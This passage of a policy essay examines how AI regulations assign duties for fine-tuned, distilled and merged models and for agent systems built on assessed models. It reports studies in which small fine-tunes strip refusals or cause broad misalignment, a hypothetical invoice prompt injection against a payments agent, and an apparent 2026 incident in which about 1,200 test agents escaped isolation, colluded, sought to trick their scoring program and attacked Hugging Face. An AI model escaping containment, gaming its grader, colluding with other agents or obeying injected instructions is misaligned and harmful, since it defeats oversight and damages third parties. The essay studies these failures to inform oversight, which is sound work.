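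The Commission describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it. The criterion is also only indicative. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, according to the AI Office's later answers to common questions, responsibility can shift depending on the level of modification and who has operational control of the result. Similarly, under the guidelines, control of the weights is an important factor when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own interface, so the developer might count as the modifier and remain responsible for the result.

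A small modifier may also have duties because of what its product does. If it sells a fine-tuned model as a tool for ranking job applicants, the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the new dates reported in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Those rules depend on the product's intended purpose, much as IEEE's levels depend on actual use. They do little about someone who fine-tunes a model for an attack.

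### Combined and distilled models

The one-third rule and the 10^25 FLOP threshold can leave no company required to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the second company used only 22% as much compute as the first, so the rule of thumb doesn't make it a provider, and the first company didn't make the change. Neither has to notify the Commission unless the Commission decides that the modification was significant anyway.

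Merging causes a similar problem. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that went into a merged model. A developer that merges two of its own models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, therefore has a model above the threshold. An outsider who merges the same two models uses almost no compute, so by the rule of thumb they wouldn't be a provider.

A distilled student model, by contrast, can acquire much of its parent's ability without inheriting the parent's compute. Suppose the 5 × 10^25 base model has 500 billion parameters, and another company uses it to write a trillion tokens of private training data. Generating the data takes 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on the data takes another 1.2 × 10^23. The company must count both, along with the compute used to generate any text it discarded,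 but not the parent's training compute. The total is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a ninth of the threshold for systemic risk. If the training data were publicly accessible, the company could leave out the compute used to generate it, and the total would be 1.2 × 10^23.

If developers had to count the parent model's training compute, every student of a large model would be in the higher tier, even one that could only sort customer complaints. But excluding it means the Commission must find the dangerous students by other means, such as its power to designate models individually.

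### Models that are "similarly safe"

The EU's Code of Practice exempts a new model from external evaluation for a given risk if the model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model".

A reference model has to meet three requirements in the European Commission's text:

- It was on the market before the Code was published, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with acceptable results and a Model Report sent to the AI Office.
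- The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. For someone else's model, the signatory needs everything it would have needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.
- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference in three ways. It looks for any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. It runs light benchmarks, on which the new model must not score meaningfully higher. It also checks for known differences in design, behaviour, safeguards or access that could materially increase the risk. It has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for whatever it doesn't know about the reference.

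A developer might fully assess a large model and then distil a smaller one from it. If the smaller model scores lower on every biology and cyber benchmark, has the same filters, and can be reached by customers only through the developer's servers, it should qualify for the exemption. This seems sensible, since a month of external testing would probably add little.

Now suppose the developer publishes the sibling's weights. Its benchmark scores are the same, but anyone can remove its refusals and run it without filters, which wasn't possible with the large model. This creates a materially different route to harm, so the sibling shouldn't qualify unless the developer can show that even an unprotected copy adds no material risk. The comparison handles this case better than the one-third rule because it includes how people will get access to the model.

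A stronger successor will usually fail to qualify because it scores higher than the reference model on the benchmarks, so it will need a full external evaluation. It could still qualify for one risk and not another. A successor trained mainly to write better code might be no better than the reference model at biology, so only its cyber abilities would need outside evaluators. The signatory can also reuse any part of the earlier assessment that still applies.

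The exemption's main weakness is its loose requirements for the reference model. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having been through the Code's process, and a newer one may have been exempt from external evaluation. A signatory could also compare each new model with the one before it, and because minor gains don't disqualify a model, they could add up. If each model is 2% more capable than the last, the tenth successor is about 22% more capable than the original. IEEE's warning about problems hidden in an earlier system applies here too. A regulator could prevent most of this drift by requiring every reference model to have had its own external evaluation for the risk in question.

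A reference can also lose its status, for instance after an incident reveals an ability that testers missed. The signatory then has six months to replace it or complete the skipped work for every model that relied on it. If a whole family of models relied on it, the signatory would need several evaluations at once from the same few specialists, while the models would normally stay on the market.

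### Derivatives in US state law

California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes towards a model's compute. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24, the model crosses the 10^26 threshold. The law has no one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes a frontier developer by crossing the threshold with its own compute, so adding 10^22 operations to another company's frontier model doesn't make it one.

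SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but doesn't define the phrase. A large frontier developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The test could use compute, benchmark scores or something else, so two developers could treat the same change differently. A smaller frontier developer needs no framework, so it doesn't have to publish its test.

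The company that adds 10^22 operations also falls outside the laws in New York and Illinois, because they use the same definitions. In Illinois, the yearly auditor could check whether a large developer had followed its own definition of a substantial modification, but wouldn't have to judge the definition itself.

None of this deals well with distillation. New York's original RAISE Act had a separate clause covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment brought in California's definitions, which have no such clause. Even the original clause wouldn't have covered the 20-billion-parameter student model described above, because its computing would cost less than $1 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

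| Question | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer's own fine-tuning count towards the threshold? | Yes | Yes |
| When does an outside modifier become responsible? | As a rule of thumb, above a third of the original compute | When it has itself used more than 10^26 operations |
| When does a change require new work from the original developer? | When it materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable (signatories of the Code) | When the developer considers the model substantially modified |
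| Does a distilled model inherit its parent's compute? | No | No rule for it |

### What small fine-tunes can change

All these compute rules assume that a small amount of training makes a small difference, but experiments have contradicted this for safeguards and behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and the model then followed harmful instructions it had previously refused. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less, so a company could damage a model's safeguards without meaning to.

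A narrow fine-tune can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The questions were chosen to bring out the effect, so 20% isn't the rate in everyday use. But a company that tested only its model's coding would have missed this change.

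If each example had 500 tokens, training the 500-billion-parameter base model for one pass over 6,000 examples would take 9 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about one two-millionth of the compute that would make the modifier a provider under the one-third rule. A compute threshold low enough to catch such changes would also catch nearly every fine-tune.

How much of the base model's assessment still applies to a derivative depends on what has changed. If a fine-tune only removes refusals, earlier capability tests on a version without refusals still apply, but the tests of the safeguards don't. After a change like the one in Betley and colleagues' experiment, the tests of what the model *tends* to do no longer apply either.

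A fine-tune that adds a dangerous ability is the most serious case, because it can put the model in a higher tier. This is a particular concern when a developer tries to earn a lower tier by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. If someone can restore the missing knowledge with a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning, testing the base model alone understates what an attacker could do with its weights.

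### Light duties or a capability test

There are strong reasons not to require assessments from small modifiers. The European Commission wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its appointment letters can't afford a biological evaluation that costs more than a hundred times as much as the fine-tuning. It also lacks the experts to run one, and few people would want thousands of small companies handling tests about making pathogens. The few hundred specialists in external assessment couldn't run the evaluations for all these companies either. Wherever the threshold is set, a criminal who fine-tunes a model to plan an attack won't report the modification.

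On the other side, under the Commission's principle, a modifier becomes responsible when it significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk. A capability test would apply that principle directly, while the one-third rule replaces it with a compute threshold that dangerous changes made with little compute will almost never reach. The clinic and a company that publishes a model trained to write cyberattacks may both have used 10^22 FLOP, but it makes little sense to give them the same duties.

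A regulator could get most of the benefit of a capability test without requiring one from every modifier. It could require a short screening test only when a modifier gives a specific reason for concern, such as training on virology or exploit code, deliberately removing refusals, or publishing the weights of a model previously available only through an interface. The clinic would do none of these, so it would not need a test. The company with the cyber model would have to run or pay for the screening test, and would need a deeper one if its model did clearly better than the base model.

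This still relies on the modifier to come forward. When customers fine-tune through the base developer's servers, the developer can see the training data and run the screen itself. If the weights are public, nobody has that access, so the only reliable time to test for dangerous derivatives is before the base model's release.

### Testing derivatives before they exist

OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in two areas. For biology, they trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating threats. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

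The modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both areas. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the weights.

The study is more useful than an ordinary capability test because it estimates what a capable attacker could turn the model into. However, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and had an interest in the result. The study also covered only two kinds of harm and used the training methods of 2025. OpenAI can't recall the weights, and someone with better methods or data a year later might get more harmful capability out of them.

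The EU's Code already points towards this kind of test. Signatories must make their safeguards robust against fine-tuning attacks, taking account of how they release the model, and the Code suggests fine-tuning as one method of elicitation. The Commission's argument for the one-third rule also supports such a test. The rule makes those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect systemic risk, which suggests that providers should foresee the effects of smaller changes.

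The base model's external assessor should test a few foreseeable derivatives, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights or offer fine-tuning. For a model near a biological threshold, the assessor could remove the refusals, then fine-tune a copy on relevant scientific papers with a plausible attacker's budget. Three such fine-tunes of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $21,000 in computing. Specialists' time would cost more, which is a reason to choose a few severe cases rather than imitate every customer.

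The assessor could then state which derivatives the assessment covers, just as the supplier of a brake sensor states its assumptions about the car. The assessment might cover fine-tunes of up to 10^22 FLOP that add no virology or exploit data and stay on the developer's servers. The clinic could see at once that its model was covered for biological and cyber misuse, though it would still have to check the quality of its own letters. Anyone whose modifications fell outside those limits would know they needed a new screen. The statement should also have an expiry date, because better fine-tuning methods could make it wrong even for derivatives within the limits.

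## Agent systems built on an assessed model

A company can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, for example by connecting it to a bank account, letting it read email, or running a thousand copies at once. The result is an agent system, which combines a model with tools, memory and controlling software (called a harness or scaffold) so that it can act over many steps. How much of the model's assessment carries over to the agent depends on the seventh condition for a workable tier, which is that rules set how the tier passes between a whole system and its parts.

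A hypothetical bookkeeping firm with eight employees pays bills for 200 small businesses. It connects a model to its clients' bank accounts, which together hold $12 million. The firm hasn't altered the model, which is in the top tier because it can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

### The highest-level rule

IEEE gives a software system the highest integrity level of any of its parts. Applied to AI tiers, this rule would put the bookkeeping agent in the top tier, along with every other product built on the same model, including a service that translates hotel descriptions. Assessors would have to examine thousands of products in depth, and most of that work would repeat the tests of hacking ability that the developer's evaluators had already run.

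The same rule can also set the level too low. Suppose the firm switches to a weaker model that is below every threshold. The agent has one tool that reads email and another that makes payments. None of the AI schemes puts either tool in a high tier, so the agent's tier is low too. But a fraudster could email an invoice containing text that the model treats as an instruction, and the agent could then send the fraudster a client's money. An agent with only one of the two tools couldn't make this mistake.

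Both faults have the same cause. A V&V team takes the highest level among a system's parts only after grading each part for its role in that system and raising the level of any part that can influence a more critical one. An AI model already has a tier before the system is built, so a regulator who copied only the final step, taking the highest level, would leave out the analysis that step depends on.

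### Judging a part in place of the whole

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a part, or a simplified version, as if it were the whole. They describe four kinds, and assessments of agents are prone to all of them.

The first is "portfolio blindness". A developer usually runs many versions of a model, including research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might find that a public coding agent always asks before running a command, and never learn that the developer's own engineers use a version that changes live servers without asking.

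Configuration drift makes a correct finding go out of date. The weights stay the same, but the developer or a customer changes the instructions, filters, memory or tools. For example, evaluators might test a customer service agent that can only look up orders. If, a month later, the retailer also lets it issue refunds, their report no longer describes the agent in use.

A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts is safe. A model might refuse to write a phishing campaign, while an agent built on it splits the job into a staff list, a polite letter and a mass mailing. Each copy of the model receives only a harmless request. Conversely, strong controls in the surrounding system can keep the risk low even if the model is worrying on its own.

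The fourth error is judging a company's security by its best-protected boundary. A developer may require customers of its agent to log in and monitor them for abuse, yet keep the model's weights on a poorly protected research server. Someone who stole the weights could run the same agent without its filters or requests for approval.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the developer's whole company. This would catch many of the developer's errors, but the bookkeeping firm is a different company, and the developer's auditor will probably never see how the firm has connected the model to the bank.

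### One model in different software

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, show how much a harness can matter. The score compares how efficiently a model plays with how efficiently people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

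| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both settings are at the maximum. Better memory also helped more than extra reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

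Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

Changing the harness has raised other models' scores too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when researchers retained its reasoning and condensed its history. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Both companies have an interest in showing that their software helps, and the Strands result needs independent confirmation.

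These puzzle games show that an evaluator who uses a simple harness can badly underestimate a model, though they don't show how much a better harness would help someone attack a hospital. A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because the score roughly tripled for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose by a little over half for Astra at maximum effort. Evaluators who set a model's tier should therefore use the strongest harness that a capable attacker could build.

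Surrounding software can also make a model behave better. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). A company that used the model without them couldn't rely on tests of ChatGPT.

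Agents are also harder to test with methods designed for simpler systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices, identified eight underlying assumptions about the system under test, and traced how agents' properties violate them.

### Many agents acting together

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of agents being dangerous in combination. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions.

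Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored their work, and they sought clues about that program at Hugging Face.

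The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

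The agents also influenced one another's judgement. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testing one agent alone would have revealed little about how it would respond to such pressure.

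The highest-level rule gives 1,200 copies of a model the same tier as one copy, so it would not have accounted for any danger added by the number of copies. Portfolio blindness was also a risk, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. An audit of the company's public products could have overlooked it.

The evidence has limits. The outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on one week of activity. Their conclusion about what a single agent could have done is a judgement about what was likely. The agents also ran without protections that OpenAI uses elsewhere. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the researchers didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

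Even so, the case shows why assessors can't rely on a system's design to decide what to test. As designed, OpenAI's system was 1,200 separate agents, with no group to assess. Assessors would have needed to test whether the separation held and what the agents would do if it failed.

### Who must assess the payments agent

The EU's Code of Practice applies to providers of designated models, not to AI systems. But under the European Commission's text, providers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing power available while the model runs. A developer that sells its model for office work can foresee that customers will connect it to email and payments, so it should test that combination for systemic risks. The developer can't foresee the bookkeeping firm's approval process or bank account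 limits.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply according to a product's intended purpose, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that pays invoices. The US state laws don't cover the firm either, since it only buys access to a model, and a $12 million loss would be far below their $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage.

| What needs checking | Who could check it | Who has a duty to check it under these AI laws |
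|---|---|---|
| Can the model exploit unknown flaws when it has good tools and memory? | External evaluators with a version that doesn't refuse | In the EU, the model's developer; if it has signed the Code, it must normally use outsiders |
| Does the model obey instructions hidden in emails? | The same evaluators, or the seller of the agent software | The developer, but only as far as this affects systemic risk |
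| Can a false invoice make this agent pay the wrong person? | The firm, or a consultant it hires | Probably nobody |
| Do the approval process and payment limits stop a bad payment? | The firm and its bank | Probably nobody |

Most of the danger to the firm's clients comes from the items in the last two rows. The firm has good reasons to check them anyway, because it could lose clients or be sued. But it may not know that hidden instructions are a problem, and could easily assume that a thoroughly assessed model is safe to connect to a bank. The Code encourages developers to cooperate with companies that build on their models, for instance through agreements to share information about systemic risks. A warning about which tools are dangerous to combine would help the firm more than a summary of biological tests.

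### Assigning levels by authority

The US Department of Defense has a way to grade software by how much control it has. Its system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, notes that engineers can't estimate the chance of a software failure from historical data, as they can for hardware. It therefore combines the severity of an accident with one of five "software control categories":

1. Autonomous software controls something dangerous, and nobody can reliably step in before harm occurs.
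2. Semi-autonomous software also has control, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent protections against each known hazard.
4. Influential software only informs an operator's decisions.
5. Software with no safety impact has no control over anything dangerous and provides no safety information.

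The combination gives an index from 1 to 5, and each value has a minimum set of tasks. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) calls this use of control categories unique to the standard. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the categories as relevant to AI and autonomy software.

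The standard was written for software that controls hardware, but its definition of harm includes financial loss, so it is easy to adapt to the bookkeeping firm. A loss of $10 million or more is "catastrophic", and a loss between $100,000 and $1 million is "marginal".

| What the agent may do | Control category | Largest loss | Index | Minimum tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay any bill without approval | 1 | $12 million | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
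| Pay any bill, with a one-day delay in which a separate system can cancel it | 2 | $12 million | 1 | The same |
| Prepare payments for an employee to release, with several independent checks | 3 | $12 million | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth |
| Flag suspicious invoices for an employee | 4 | $12 million | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
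| Pay without approval, but only up to $80,000 a day | 1 | $800,000 | 3 | The same as for flagging invoices |

The last row assumes that the bank enforces the limit and the firm reviews its accounts every ten working days. In this example, limiting the money lowers the index more than requiring an employee's approval does. That seems right, because an employee who releases 300 payments a day may stop reading them. Boeing made a similar mistake when it relied on pilots to react quickly to MCAS.

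This approach separates the bookkeeping agent from the hotel translator even if both use the same model. It also meets the third condition, a fixed list of minimum tasks, and makes skipped work visible. A programme that doesn't complete the tasks for index 1 must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The manager must then either pay for the tasks or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

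However, it has three weaknesses for AI agents. The first is that the extra task at index 1 is an analysis of the code, and nobody can read a model's weights as engineers read code. The firm could analyse the software that connects the model to the bank, but it would have to assess the model itself another way, such as by running more tests with false invoices.

The standard is also about accidents, and its definition of a mishap, quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), covers only unintentional harm. Invoice fraud is intentional, so the firm would have to add deliberate attacks to the hazards it considers.

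The most serious weakness of the control categories is that they describe the authority an agent has been given, while a capable agent may obtain more. OpenAI hadn't authorised its test agents to control anything outside their isolated computers. A team that trusted the isolation could have put the agents in category 5, which requires no safety testing.

If a model's tier indicates that it is good at finding software flaws, assessors should grade the agent by the authority it could plausibly obtain, including through any passwords stored within its reach. The bank should enforce the bookkeeping firm's $80,000 limit, because a model in the top cyber tier might get around a limit in the firm's own software.

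### Changes and the provider's responsibility

Another proposal is to reassess an agent whenever its tools or permissions change, much as V&V managers do when someone proposes a change to software. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of settings that change quickly.

Reassessing an agent system after it changes is the best remedy for configuration drift, but fully reviewing every change would be impractical. Agents can gain new tools every week, and a business such as a bookkeeping firm may be unable to afford even one audit at the lowest assurance level. A sensible rule would require a new check only when a change lets the agent spend more, contact new people, run unsupervised for longer, or work with other agents.

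Replacing the model should count as a change too, even if the new one is more capable and seems better behaved. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. A firm that replaced Astra with a cheaper model could end up with a system that goes beyond its authorised target, even if its permissions stayed the same.

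Reviews of changes start when a person changes something, so they can miss changes that agents make. At OpenAI, the agents opened the channels between themselves, and only monitoring or a test of the isolation could have revealed that the configuration was no longer the one OpenAI had approved.

The remaining proposal is to hold the model's provider responsible for the agents that customers build. The provider knows the model best, can often see how it is used, and could spread the cost of one assessment over thousands of customers. There also aren't enough evaluators for every small firm to hire one.

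But the provider doesn't control the bookkeeping firm's bank limits, and if the provider had to pay for every loss, the firm would have less reason to set them. The provider might also refuse to serve small customers, or forbid useful tools that most customers handle safely. If the model's weights are public, the provider may not even know the agent exists.

The provider could instead be responsible for what it can test and for stating the limits of those tests. Its external evaluators would test the model with strong tools, both as a single agent and in groups of agents. The provider would then publish the conditions the assessment covers, much as a base model's assessor could list the fine-tunes covered by its assessment. The conditions might include a maximum number of cooperating agents, an approved harness, and no combination of outside email with unlimited payments.

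If the bookkeeping firm stayed within those conditions, it would have to check only its own arrangements. It could send the agent false invoices in a test account, confirm that the bank rejects payments over the limit, and repeat both checks whenever it adds a tool. If it wanted the agent to move all $12 million without approval, it would be outside the conditions and would need someone independent to assess the whole system first.
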